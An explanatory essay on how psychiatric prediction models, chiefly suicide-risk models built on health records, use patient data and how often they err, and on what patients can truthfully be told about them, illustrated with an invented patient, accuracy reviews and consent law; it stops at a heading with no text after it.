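# Telling patients how a psychiatric prediction model works and what it cannot do

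## What a psychiatric prediction model takes in and gives out

A psychiatric prediction model is a formula or trained program that uses data about a patient to estimate either a current condition or a future outcome. Researchers and health systems have built such models mainly to estimate suicide risk from health records, screen for depression, predict relapse in people with psychosis, and rank antidepressants for a particular person.

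Psychiatric prediction models use many kinds of data. Cruz-Gonzalez, He and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, reviewed 85 studies and found models that used demographic details, clinical history, questionnaire scores, brain scans, blood markers and the content of people's language. Few such systems have reached patients. Auf, Svedberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of AI in Mental Health Services to Support Decision-Making*, looked for studies of AI systems that had at least reached a realistic test setting, and only 12 of 1,217 articles qualified.

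### From a record to a flag

Anna, an invented patient, is 34 and has been treated for depression for four years. She has an appointment next week at a mental health clinic in a large American health system. The clinic runs a suicide-risk model. Anna does nothing to start it and may not know it exists.

The inputs are already in Anna's record. One widely studied model comes from the Mental Health Research Network, a research group spanning several US health systems. According to *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data*, its inputs go back as far as five years and include age, sex, neighbourhood income, mental health and substance use diagnoses, past suicide attempts, injuries and poisonings, hospital and emergency visits, and psychiatric drugs. The model also uses answers to the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, if the clinic has them.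 Missed appointments may also be informative. *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use* cites research suggesting that people whose outpatient visits become erratic or stop may be at particular risk. If Anna lost her job last month, the model cannot take that into account, because the records behind such models hold no measure of life events, as *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* notes.

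Researchers use the records of past patients to work out how much each item should count in the model. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, used 25.8 million mental health visits that 3.1 million people made in seven health systems between 2009 and 2017. For each visit, the researchers had the record as it stood that day and could look up whether a suicide attempt followed within 90 days. The simplest model they used, a logistic regression, gives each item a weight, adds up the weights that apply to the patient and converts the total into a probability. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that best reproduce what happened to past patients. The researchers then measured performance on the visits of about three in ten patients, which they had held back from fitting. Anna's estimate therefore describes how often an attempt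 followed when other people's records looked like hers.

Shortreed and colleagues also found that more complicated models with about 1,500 predictors, including neural networks, were at best slightly more accurate than a logistic regression with about 100. This affects what a clinic can tell Anna, because a list of weights is much easier to describe than a neural network.

The model's output is a probability. Suppose Anna's is 3%. If the model is right, about 97 of every 100 people with that output will not attempt suicide in the next 90 days. That is still a high output for this clinic. Suppose it puts her visit at the 96th percentile, higher than all but 4 in 100 visits.

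Whether 3% is enough to give Anna a flag, the mark that tells staff to act, depends on a cut-off that health system leaders usually choose. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* describes them weighing how many people in need a cut-off would catch against the unnecessary interventions it would cause and the staff available to respond. Whether a patient is flagged therefore depends partly on the clinic's staffing as well as on the patient. Cut-offs differ between health systems. *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022) studied two pilots. Kaiser Permanente Washington flagged patients above the 95th percentile, which would include Anna. HealthPartners, a system based mainly in Minnesota and Wisconsin, listed the top 2.5%, which would leave her out. The US veterans'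 programme identifies the top 0.1%.

Health systems also differ in who sees the model's output. At Kaiser Permanente Washington, the flag appeared in the clinician's schedule, and staff had a card that explained which data the model used and suggested wording for the conversation. Clinicians did not tell patients that an alert had prompted their questions; they presented the conversation as "checking in". At HealthPartners, case managers telephoned people on a weekly list without describing the model. On the rare occasions when a new patient asked why they had called, they mentioned a new tool for finding members who might need more support. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a model has silently calculated scores at the start of visits since 2019. The alerts meant for clinicians stayed off during the research in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*.

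Anna would notice the flag only through what the clinician does next. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in clinics across three health systems. Patients usually fill in the PHQ-9, whose last question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. If Anna reports no such thoughts, usual care may stop there. But if the model has flagged her, the protocol calls for a full structured suicide assessment, as though she had answered yes.

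### The other three uses

Depression screening estimates whether a patient is depressed now, whereas the suicide model estimates risk over the next 90 days. The oldest screening tool is a questionnaire with a cut-off on the total score, which is itself a simple prediction model. Newer models use recorded speech. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* lists the signs they can use: lower and flatter pitch, slower speech, more first-person pronouns, and more negative words. With either method, a positive result is a reason to hold a diagnostic interview. Patients will usually know that some kind of assessment is taking place, because they have filled in a form or spoken into a microphone.

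Psychosis involves some loss of contact with reality, such as hearing voices that others cannot. Relapse has no agreed definition, but *A systematic review of passive data for remote monitoring in psychosis* describes it as typically a return or worsening of symptoms, after a stable period, that significantly changes the person's care. The data used to predict relapse arrive continuously. Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse*, describe CONNECT, a British system under development that will combine smartphone questionnaires with sensor data from phones and wearable devices, such as location and movement. Its algorithm is meant to alert the patient, the clinical team or both, so the patient might be the first to see the flag. The field is at an early stage. Ghelfi, Healy and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Detect Psychosis Relapse*, found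 only ten studies, ranging from 7 to 268 participants, and researchers have not replicated most of the findings.

Some tools rank antidepressants instead of producing a flag. PETRUSHKA, which Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025) describe in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, takes in a patient's clinical details and the side effects the patient most wants to avoid, and returns an ordered list of drugs for the patient and clinician to discuss.

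### The vocabulary of error

Every one of these models makes mistakes, and the literature describes them with five terms.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition or event whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, because the model then flags more people both with and without the condition or event.

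Sensitivity and specificity start from people whose true state is already known. A patient who has just been flagged doesn't know their true state and wants to know what the flag means. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who do have the condition or event, answers that question. It can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are high, as they were in *The Ability of the Hopkins Symptom Checklist-5 to Identify Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, a study of a five-question checklist for anxiety and depression in the general population. The results imply that if 100 people took the checklist, 16 would score above the cut-off and only 3 of those would have a diagnosis.

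The reason is the base rate, which is how common the condition or event is among the people assessed. When it is rare, false alarms easily outnumber correct flags. Base rates differ greatly across the four uses. In the data of Shortreed and colleagues, a suicide attempt followed 0.65% of visits to mental health specialists within 90 days. In *Using smartphone-based assessment of social experience to predict relapse in first-episode psychosis*, 20.1% of the 256 people with a first episode of psychosis relapsed within 12 months. The longer period is not nearly enough to explain the difference.

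Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and what happens. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 people with an output of 10% have the event. A model can rank people correctly by risk and still be badly calibrated. The 100-predictor suicide model was well calibrated over most of its range, but for the 1% of visits with the highest outputs, the average predicted probability of an attempt was 14.9%, while attempts followed 10.4% of those visits. The model therefore overestimated risk for the patients most likely to be told about their result.

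### Consent and shared decisions

Most discussion of what patients should hear is based on two ideas from general medicine. The older is informed consent, the rule that a person must give permission before treatment. University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's *Informed Consent* lists the usual three conditions. The decision must be voluntary, made without pressure from staff or family. It must be informed, meaning the person knows the benefits, risks, reasonable alternatives and what may happen without treatment. The person must also have capacity, the ability to understand the information and decide. In its code of ethics, the American Medical Association (2024) asks physicians to explain the diagnosis, the nature and purpose of what they recommend, and the burdens, risks and expected benefits of every option, including no treatment.

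Neither the Liverpool definition nor the American list clearly covers prediction models. The Liverpool definition applies to any treatment, test or examination, and Anna's clinic has done none of these in the ordinary sense, because it has only run a calculation on data it already held. The American list does not mention the tools that helped a physician reach a recommendation.

Shared decision-making goes beyond asking the patient's permission, because clinician and patient choose together, using the evidence and the patient's preferences. *Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) breaks it into three steps that a busy clinician could remember. Choice talk makes sure the patient knows there is more than one reasonable option. Option talk describes the options and their harms and benefits in more detail, often with a leaflet, diagram or website. Decision talk helps the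 patient work out what matters most to them and decide. The steps can overlap and repeat, and patients may want to go home and talk to other people before deciding. Elwyn and colleagues also warn that handing patients all the responsibility can leave them feeling abandoned. A later version, summarised in *The role of specialty palliative care interdisciplinary team members*, calls the first step team talk and adds an offer of support and a conversation about the patient's goals.

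A ranked list of antidepressants fits directly into option talk, but a suicide flag arrives before anyone has raised a choice. The clinician could share later choices with the patient, such as which kind of therapy to try or whether to write a safety plan, without mentioning the model. I think most advocates of shared decision-making would still be uneasy, because its definition includes sharing the best available evidence and the clinic would be withholding some. The clinic could reply that a 3% estimate from a model with many false alarms may be poor evidence about Anna in particular, and that the structured assessment that follows is better evidence.

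### Four things a patient might be told

"Telling patients about the model" can mean several different things, which the word disclosure covers as a group. For Anna they would be:

1. That the clinic uses a model. This is notice. She would learn that a program goes through patients' records before appointments, and nothing more.
2. How it works. The program uses diagnoses, prescriptions and visits from the past five years, it rests on what happened to earlier patients, and it has no information about her life outside the health system.
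3. How often it errs: how many of the people it flags go on to make an attempt, and how many attempts happen among people it did not flag.
4. What it returned for her. This could be the 3%, the flag, or both. It could also include an explanation, an account of which items in her record pushed the output up.

A clinic can give any of these without the others. HealthPartners case managers gave partial notice to patients who asked. The staff card at Kaiser Permanente Washington contained much of the second item, but only for clinicians. Some combinations are worse than others. If Anna hears that she is in the top 5% for suicide risk but nothing about errors, she may well conclude that an attempt is likely, even though it is very unlikely according to the same model.

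### Why psychiatry is a special case

Much of the above would also apply to prediction models in other specialties, such as heart-attack calculators. Psychiatry differs in a few ways that directly affect how to explain a model to patients.

Clinicians diagnose depression from what patients report and how they behave, with no laboratory test or scan to support the judgement. A model fitted to past diagnoses is therefore fitted to past clinicians' opinions, and a patient who doubts a flag cannot check it with a blood test. Even suicide attempts, which are events rather than opinions, can be recorded ambiguously. The codes in the records that Shortreed and colleagues used do not separate self-harm with suicidal intent from self-harm without it.

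Labels also carry stigma, and people can feel judged when they are monitored. Eisner and colleagues interviewed 58 people with psychosis, and some feared that clinicians would judge their movements or routines and felt pressure to change them. Monitoring may also worsen suspicion in people whose illness involves it. "I could get a bit paranoid and start leaving my phone at home," one said. The interviewees had not yet used the system, and judgement by staff is only one part of stigma, so this is suggestive evidence at most.

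Most countries' laws allow doctors to detain and treat some psychiatric patients against their will, which already makes it harder for consent to be voluntary. Shortreed and colleagues say that the positive predictive value of suicide models is too low to rely on them for involuntary holds. Stumbo and colleagues designed a trial that leaves every treatment decision to the clinician, and they stress this because patients and clinicians have worried about coercion. But a flag sets off an assessment that can end in a referral to an emergency department or a hospital ward, so a patient who knows this has a reason to be careful about what she says.

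The most awkward feature of suicide models is that clinics want them partly because patients' own answers are not enough. *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use* cites research finding that between a third and a half of patients denied suicidal thoughts before an attempt. Stumbo and colleagues hope the model will identify people who skip or refuse the questionnaire, don't believe they are at risk, or deliberately hide it. Telling Anna about the model also tells her that the clinic has another source of information on a question she has already answered, and she might speak more or less freely as a result.

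## Accuracy studies: which error rates a patient can truthfully be given

If Anna asks her clinician how often the model is wrong, the answer has to come from an accuracy study. Researchers run the model on the records of patients whose outcomes they already know, then count how often its output matches the outcome. Dozens of these studies cover suicide and self-harm. In 2025 two teams reviewed this literature and reached conclusions that look hard to reconcile.

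### Two reviews of suicide models

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies of machine-learning models, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. From each study they took the numbers of flagged and unflagged people who did and did not go on to have the event. If a study reported several cut-offs, they used the 95th percentile, the cut-off Kaiser Permanente Washington also chose.

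Most of the studies were cohort studies, which look at who in a whole group of patients had the event. In these, pooled sensitivity was 45% for suicide and 46% for self-harm, and specificity was 95% for both. The models therefore did not flag more than half of the people who later died by suicide or harmed themselves. Positive predictive value was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm.

Case-control studies reported better accuracy. In this design, researchers select a group of people who had the event and a comparison group who did not, often in equal numbers. Pooled sensitivity for self-harm was 82%, but the design tends to overstate accuracy. Before taking a number from a single paper, a clinician should check how the researchers chose their patients.

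Spittal and colleagues rated 3 of the 53 studies at low risk of bias, 26 at high risk and 24 as unclear. They concluded that the models were no better than older risk scales, and too inaccurate to use for screening patients or deciding who gets intensive treatment. They saw no reason to change the clinical guidelines that advise against using risk scores to allocate care.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, included any statistical model, not only machine learning, and found 167. They focused on external validation, which means testing a model on patients other than those used to build it. Only 14 of the models had been externally validated, and five of those did well. One was OxMIS, which estimates the one-year risk of suicide in people with severe mental illness. The other four, from a team led by Simon, estimate the risk of suicide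 attempts and deaths in the 90 days after a mental health or general medical visit. Seyedsalehi and colleagues concluded that blanket criticism of suicide models' performance is not evidence-based.

The two teams mostly agree about the quality of the research. Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated every model-building study and 27 of the 29 external validations at high risk of bias. Both teams also found that the models rank patients fairly well. The usual measure of ranking is the c-index, also called the AUC when the outcome is yes or no. It is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a person who has the event than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The median c-index in the external validations was 0.81, and Spittal and colleagues' pooled figures ranged from 0.69 to 0.93.

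The two groups disagree about how to judge a model. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) had already argued in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that sorting patients into high and low risk is a poor use of a model that can estimate a probability, and that critics give positive predictive value too much weight. Spittal and colleagues judged models on how well they sort patients because hospitals use them that way.

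Simon's model for suicide deaths after mental health visits appears in both reviews. Seyedsalehi and colleagues count it among the five good models. Spittal and colleagues list it with a sensitivity of 48%, a specificity of 96% and a positive predictive value of 0.3%, which means that about 3 in every 1,000 flagged visits were followed by a suicide within 90 days. Both descriptions are correct, because the c-index compares pairs of people, one who had the event and one who did not, and so does not reflect how rare the event is. A model can therefore rank patients well and still produce flags that are nearly always false alarms.

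Which review matters more to a patient depends on what the clinic tells her. If it tells Anna only that the program flagged her, she needs the positive predictive value. If it gives her a probability, such as 3%, she needs to know whether the model's probabilities match how often the outcome occurs.

The Oxford group also has a stake in the results. Thomas Fanshawe and Seena Fazel, who co-wrote the more favourable review, helped to develop OxMIS. Both also worked on its test in Finland, reported in *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland* (Sariaslan, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2023). The results may still be right, but a test by an unconnected team would be more convincing.

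### Ten thousand patients

Sensitivity and specificity are easy to misread as percentages, so it helps to convert them into numbers of patients. For example, a model with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, close to the pooled figures above, might be used on 10,000 patients, of whom 1 in 100 will have the event.

- 100 patients will have the event. The model flags 50 of them and misses 50.
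- 9,900 patients will not have the event. The model flags 5% of them, which is 495 people.
- The model flags 545 people in total. Of these, 50 have the event and 495 do not.

A flagged patient's chance of having the event is 50 in 545, or about 1 in 11. An unflagged patient's chance is 50 in 9,455, or about 1 in 190. The general rule is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

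Odds give the same answer more quickly. Dividing sensitivity by (1 − specificity) gives the positive likelihood ratio, here 50% ÷ 5% = 10. Before the model runs, the odds of the event are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by 10, making them 10 to 99, a probability of about 1 in 11.

If the event instead happens to 1 in 1,000 patients and the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, 10 of the 10,000 patients will have the event. The model will flag 5 of them, along with about 500 patients who will not have it. Only about 1 in 100 flagged patients will have the event.

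Spittal and colleagues calculated the positive predictive value for real populations, using a likelihood ratio of 10. It was 0.1% for suicide in the general population, where the yearly rate is about 1 in 10,000; 17% for suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, where the rate is 2%; and 66% for repeated self-harm in that same year, where the rate is 16%. At a base rate of 2%, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 50, roughly five times what the studies found, for a flagged patient to be more likely than not to have the predicted outcome. The positive predictive value is lower over shorter periods because fewer events occur in them. About 6.5% of people harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks, when a warning would be most useful.

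A clinician cannot simply quote a patient a predictive value from a review. The pooled value for suicide was 6%, but the value at visits like Anna's was 0.3%, so the pooled value would overstate her risk about twentyfold.

Some true statements are also misleading. In the first example, the model is right about 50 people it flagged and 9,405 it did not. A clinic could truthfully say that the model is correct for 95% of patients, but a program that never flagged anybody would be correct for 99%.

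### Moving the cut-off

A clinic that dislikes missing 50 people can lower the cut-off, and one that dislikes 495 false alarms can raise it. OxSATS, a tool built on Swedish data, estimates the risk of suicide after a person comes to hospital for self-harm. HealthDay's *Assessment Tool Developed for Predicting Suicide Risk After Self-Harm* reports that with a cut-off of 1%, its sensitivity for suicide within 12 months was 82% and its specificity 54%. At the other extreme, a model for suicide deaths from Shortreed and colleagues had a sensitivity of 13.6% and a specificity of 99%, as listed by Spittal and colleagues. Applying each pair of figures to the same 10,000 patients, with an event in 1 of 100, gives:

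| Cut-off | Flagged | Flagged, with the event | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (OxSATS, 82% and 54%) | 4,636 | 82 | 4,554 | 18 |
| Middle (worked example, 50% and 95%) | 545 | 50 | 495 | 50 |
| High (Shortreed and colleagues, 13.6% and 99%) | 113 | 14 | 99 | 86 |

The rows come from different models, so they only approximate what would happen as one model's cut-off moved. Still, raising a cut-off generally reduces false alarms and misses more people. Moving from the low to the middle cut-off removes about 4,000 false alarms and misses 32 more people. Moving from the middle to the high cut-off misses another 36, and a flagged person still has only about a 1 in 8 chance of the event.

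Error rates also depend on the prediction period. *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare* reports that OxSATS, at the same 1% cut-off, has a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 71% over six months. The cut-off is stricter over six months than over twelve because fewer people reach a 1% risk in the shorter period.

A model that misses most events can still be worth running. Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation in which a programme of active contact and follow-up was cost-effective once sensitivity reached 17% at a specificity of 95%. They object that many people below the cut-off would also have benefited. A patient can learn little from cost-effectiveness about what an individual flag means, and an unflagged patient should not take the absence of a flag as an all-clear, since half of all events in the worked example happen to unflagged people.

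### Can a patient take the percentage literally?

Two models for depression after childbirth show why calibration decides whether a clinic can pass on a probability at all.

In *A multimodal feature fusion model integrating voice acoustic features*, Han, Yue and colleagues (2026) recorded new mothers each describing three pictures at a hospital in Qingdao, China, the day before they went home. The researchers combined features of each woman's voice with seven risk factors, such as poor sleep, to predict whether she would score 10 or more on a depression questionnaire 42 days after the birth. Their main model had an AUC of 0.87, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, calculated across three recordings per woman.

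The model's predicted probabilities deviated from the observed rates in the middle of the range, and a standard statistical correction barely helped. Han and colleagues write that readers should treat the probabilities as "relative risk indicators rather than precise absolute risk estimates". A woman with an output of 60% probably has a higher risk than a woman with 30%, but neither percentage is a reliable estimate of her actual risk.

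The way the researchers chose the women is a second problem. They enrolled 192, of whom 38 scored above the questionnaire's cut-off, but built the model on 32 of those 38 and 32 women who scored below it. In that balanced group, about 84 in 100 positive results would be correct. Among all the women enrolled, about 20 in 100 scored above the cut-off, so with the same sensitivity and specificity only about 57 in 100 positive results would be correct. Artificial balancing is also common in suicide research. Seyedsalehi and colleagues examined 167 models and found that the developers of 41 had corrected for the rarity of the event in some such way. Only one of the 41 was then adjusted back to the real rate. Without that adjustment, the predicted probabilities are much too high.

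The American model is easier to explain to a patient. *Stratifying Risk for Postpartum Depression at Time of Hospital Discharge* (Clapp, Castro and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 29,168 people who gave birth in eight hospitals and had no history of depression. About 9 in 100 developed postpartum depression within six months. The model remained well calibrated in its validation data, but it ranked patients less accurately than the voice model, with an AUC of 0.72. At a specificity of 90%, 28.0% of the people it flagged developed postpartum depression (the positive predictive value), and 92.2% of those it did not flag stayed free of it (the negative predictive value).

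Of 100 people this model flags, 28 develop depression and 72 do not. Of 100 it does not flag, about 8 develop depression, compared with 9 in 100 overall. Flagged people therefore have about three times the average risk, while unflagged people's risk is only slightly below average. The figures imply that the model flags only about a third of the people who become depressed.

The hospital group Mass General Brigham is less precise in its own announcement, *Machine Learning Model Helps Identify Patients at Risk of Postpartum Depression*, which describes the model as effective in ruling out postpartum depression in 90% of cases. That figure appears to be the specificity, which the researchers fixed when they set the cut-off. A new mother with a negative result could easily read it as strong reassurance, but about 91 in 100 of all mothers in the study did not develop the condition, whatever the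 model predicted.

### Two sound models, two different risks

Even a perfectly calibrated model describes a group of patients. Suppose 1,000 past patients had the same diagnoses and prescriptions as Anna, and 30 of them attempted suicide. A model that uses only diagnoses and prescriptions gives her a 3% risk. A second model also counts missed appointments. Of the 1,000 patients, 250 had missed appointments, and 15 of them (6%) attempted suicide. The other 750 had kept their appointments, and 15 of them (2%) attempted suicide. Anna has kept hers, so the second model gives her a 2% risk. Both models are perfectly calibrated and neither estimate is wrong, but the estimates differ because each is the rate for a different group.

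Real models can also give the same patient different estimates because of how they were built and whose data they learned from. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) describes an experiment outside psychiatry in which researchers trained 59,400 models to diagnose ovarian cancer, varying the training sample, the modelling choices, and the population and way of measuring. They then ran every model on the same 100 patients. Estimates for the same patient varied widely, even among models that performed well for the group as a whole. Larger training samples greatly reduced the variation due to which patients happened to be in the sample, but the variation from modelling choices and from differences between populations stayed large. A clinic therefore cannot truthfully tell Anna that learning from millions of visits makes the model's 3% estimate for her precise.

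Psychiatric evidence on this point is thinner and covers only the variation that comes from which people happen to be sampled. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* presents a model that uses information from around the time of birth. Its developers repeatedly resampled the same children, refitted the model each time and checked how much each child's estimate changed. A child with an original estimate of 20% got an estimate between 10% and 30% in 95% of the refitted models. The developers call this good stability, which is reasonable for flagging children, because that whole range is above their 8% cut-off. The difference between 1 in 10 and 3 in 10 may matter much more to parents who are told "1 in 5".

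Individual risk estimates can be far more uncertain when a model is built on a small sample. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, a methods paper about medical prediction models in general, gives an example of models built on 456 patients. Calibration looked quite stable for the group, but the plausible risks for some individuals ranged from about 0 to about 1.

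Instability can also change whether a patient near the cut-off is flagged. Anna's visit is at the 96th percentile and the cut-off is the 95th, so a slightly different version of the same model might not have flagged her.

### Other hospitals, other groups, later years

Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, tested the Swedish tool on the records of 16,130 people who had come to an Oxford hospital after self-harm. It still ranked patients reasonably well, with a c-index of 0.73 compared with 0.77 in Sweden, but its probabilities were too high. About 57 suicides occurred for every 100 the model predicted, so an Oxford patient told the unadjusted figure would have been given a risk estimate that was, on average, nearly double the observed rate.

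One cause was a lower suicide rate, with 0.7% of the Oxford patients dying by suicide within a year compared with 1.0% of the Swedish patients. Another was that the Oxford records had no information on psychiatric prescriptions, so the researchers used the Swedish average. Staff also recorded mental health problems differently. After the researchers adjusted the model to the Oxford data, predicted and observed deaths matched, as expected when a model is checked on the same data used to adjust it.

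Seyedsalehi and colleagues report that other tools have also misestimated risk. Simon's model for suicide attempts after general medical visits underestimated risk at a new centre, while his team's models for suicide deaths overestimated it two- to fourfold among the very highest outputs. One way to address this is to train a new version at each hospital. *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach* found similar AUCs, from 0.71 to 0.76, in five American health systems that each trained the same type of model on their own records. This supports training models locally, but it doesn't show that one hospital's finished model will work at another.

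Accuracy can also fall sharply in particular groups. Spittal and colleagues list a health service for American Indian patients in the south-western United States where 1.9% of the people studied harmed themselves within 90 days. Among those the model flagged, the figure was 2.5%, so a flag carried almost no information. *Factors associated with postpartum depression symptoms following antepartum hospitalization* reports an AUC of 0.67 for all patients in one study but 0.59 for those with no mental health history. By contrast, Mass General Brigham says its model performed similarly across race, ethnicity and age.

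The reported figures for teenagers look better, but they are less well tested. In *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, Liu, Li and colleagues pooled results from 42 studies and found a sensitivity of 80% for suicide attempts. Only 5 of the 42 had external validation, so a parent who hears "it catches 8 in 10" is mostly hearing how models performed on patients from the same source as their training data.

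There is less direct evidence about how fast a model's accuracy declines. Seyedsalehi and colleagues call for retesting even the five good models on more recent data. The records used for the model of Shortreed and colleagues end in 2017, so a clinic using it in 2026 would be relying on patterns of diagnosis, prescribing and record-keeping that are at least nine years old.

### When staff act on the flag

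Accuracy studies mostly look back at patients whose clinicians never saw the model's output. The 53 studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled were all retrospective cohorts or case-control studies. Their error rates therefore reflect the usual care at the time, which changes when a clinic starts acting on flags.

In the worked example, 50 of the 545 flagged people would have had the event. Suppose staff assess all 545 and the help they offer prevents 15 events. The positive predictive value then falls from about 9% to about 6% (35 of 545). A researcher who checked the model a year later would find it less accurate because the clinic's help had prevented events. Closer questioning of flagged people could raise the positive predictive value by revealing attempts that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

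Past care affects the probabilities too. If clinicians gave extra help to patients with a recent attempt, and that help worked, the model learned a lower weight for a recent attempt than it would have learned from untreated patients. Anna's 3% is the estimated risk for people like her, given the mix of care they received. It is neither her risk if she accepts help nor her risk if she declines it. A patient deciding about treatment wants to compare those two risks, but estimating them requires a trial or a similar comparison.

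### What a clinician can say, and what is usually missing

A clinician can truthfully give a patient the error rates of a model that researchers have tested on similar patients. For Anna, the closest match in Spittal and colleagues' review is a 2024 model for visits to mental health specialists in the United States. Its sensitivity for suicide or self-harm within 90 days was 42.2%, its specificity 95.3% and its positive predictive value 5.3%. The clinician could tell her, "Out of every 100 visits that a program like this flags, about 5 come before a suicide attempt or other self-harm in the next three months, and about 95 don't. It also misses more than half of the visits that come before one." This is honest as long as the clinician adds that the figures come from other clinics.

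Patients should be told exactly which event a model predicts, as well as over what period. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* reports that one method had a c-statistic of 0.74 for a combined outcome and 0.67 for suicide deaths alone. A clinic that quotes the first figure as the model's accuracy for suicide overstates what the model can do.

The wording above says "visits" because many studies count each visit separately, so one person can appear many times and one death can be counted for several visits. Of the 49 analyses in Seyedsalehi and colleagues' review that could include the same person more than once, 24 gave their sample sizes only in visits. A patient would naturally ask what share of flagged people have the event, but that figure may not be available.

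Developers checked calibration even less often, for only 15 of the 167 models, so for most models nobody can say whether about 3 in 100 patients given a risk of 3% will have the predicted outcome. Hospitals often cannot check this themselves, because only 28 of the models were published in a form that others could use. Figures for the patient's own hospital, age group or ethnic group are even rarer.

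Finally, the patient will seldom hear how uncertain her number is. Riley and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that most models give a single figure with no range. They argue that models should report one, partly because it might affect what patient and clinician decide together. Without a range, Anna's clinician cannot tell her whether 2% or 6% would have been as defensible as 3%.

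## Ethics and law: the arguments and rules on what patients must be told

Accuracy studies let Anna's clinician tell her truthfully how often the model errs. Whether the clinician must tell her this, or mention the model at all, is a question of ethics and law. Most arguments about this question were made with surgery, cancer or fertility treatment in mind, and they need some adjusting before they apply to a suicide flag.

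### The model as one more tool

Doctors do not explain how a laboratory test works, and some people think they need not explain a prediction model either. In the focus groups in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should seek permission for each type of suture, and whether a doctor on call at night would have to tell the patient about looking something up. A patient in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared the physician to a plumber, whose tools are not the customer's concern. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* notes that doctors have no precedent for asking permission before using technology to diagnose or treat, but it recommends openness.

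*Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* makes a more careful argument that patients who choose fertility treatment have already agreed that staff will select embryos, so a program that helps staff select them may not change the nature or risks of what the patients agreed to.

The householder called the plumber and the fertility patient asked for the treatment, but Anna came about her depression, and nobody asked whether she wanted an estimate of her suicide risk. The laboratory comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a patient who has a blood test knows that she gave blood. A suture involves no claim about the patient, whereas the flag puts Anna among the few patients most likely to attempt suicide, and it is probably a false alarm.

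Defenders of the tool view are right that psychiatrists have always read the notes before an appointment and formed a private estimate of risk, and that nobody expects them to announce it. If Anna's psychiatrist read the same five years of records and decided to ask harder questions, Anna would have no complaint. The model mostly adds scale. It goes through every record, including those no clinician would have opened, and replaces a private impression with a number that the clinic can store and other staff can see.

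### What a reasonable patient would want to know

Informed-consent law requires doctors to disclose information that is material to the decision. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* describes how American states differ on what counts as material. Some states base the standard on what a reasonable physician would disclose in the same circumstances, while others base it on whether a reasonable patient would consider a risk significant and want to hear about it.

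For prediction models, the choice between these tests largely determines how much a clinic must tell patients. Clinicians at Kaiser Permanente Washington told patients that they were "checking in", and few flagged patients in the US veterans' programme heard that they had been flagged. Under the physician test, a clinic could cite such practices as evidence that it has no duty to say more, but they count for little under the patient test.

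*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review about surgery, separates three issues that the phrase "consent for medical AI" combines: whether the patient validly agreed to the treatment, whether the AI's part in the recommendation matters to that decision, and whether the hospital may lawfully process the data. The review suggests judging the second issue by factors such as whether the output reaches the patient, changes the recommendation or adds uncertain risk. Software that corrects the grammar of a text the clinician has approved may need no individual disclosure, but a patient-specific risk estimate or an AI-ranked list of options needs it. That would include both Anna's 3% and PETRUSHKA's list of antidepressants.

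Information is material only in relation to a decision, and it is hard to say which decision a suicide flag bears on. A patient looking at PETRUSHKA's list is choosing a drug, but nobody has offered Anna anything yet. Her only decisions are whether to keep the appointment and how frankly to answer. The clinic may fear that she will answer less frankly if she knows about the flag, so the possible effect on her answers is both what makes the information material to her and the clinic's reason for not telling her.

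Patients decide what to tell their doctors all the time, and Anna cannot do this sensibly if she doesn't know that the clinic has a second source of information, though a defender of the clinic could say that consent law protects choices between treatments and has nothing to do with helping patients manage what their doctors find out. In surveys, large majorities want to be told when clinicians use AI. This is good evidence of what patients want, but weaker evidence that the information would change their decisions.

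### Scaling disclosure to the stakes

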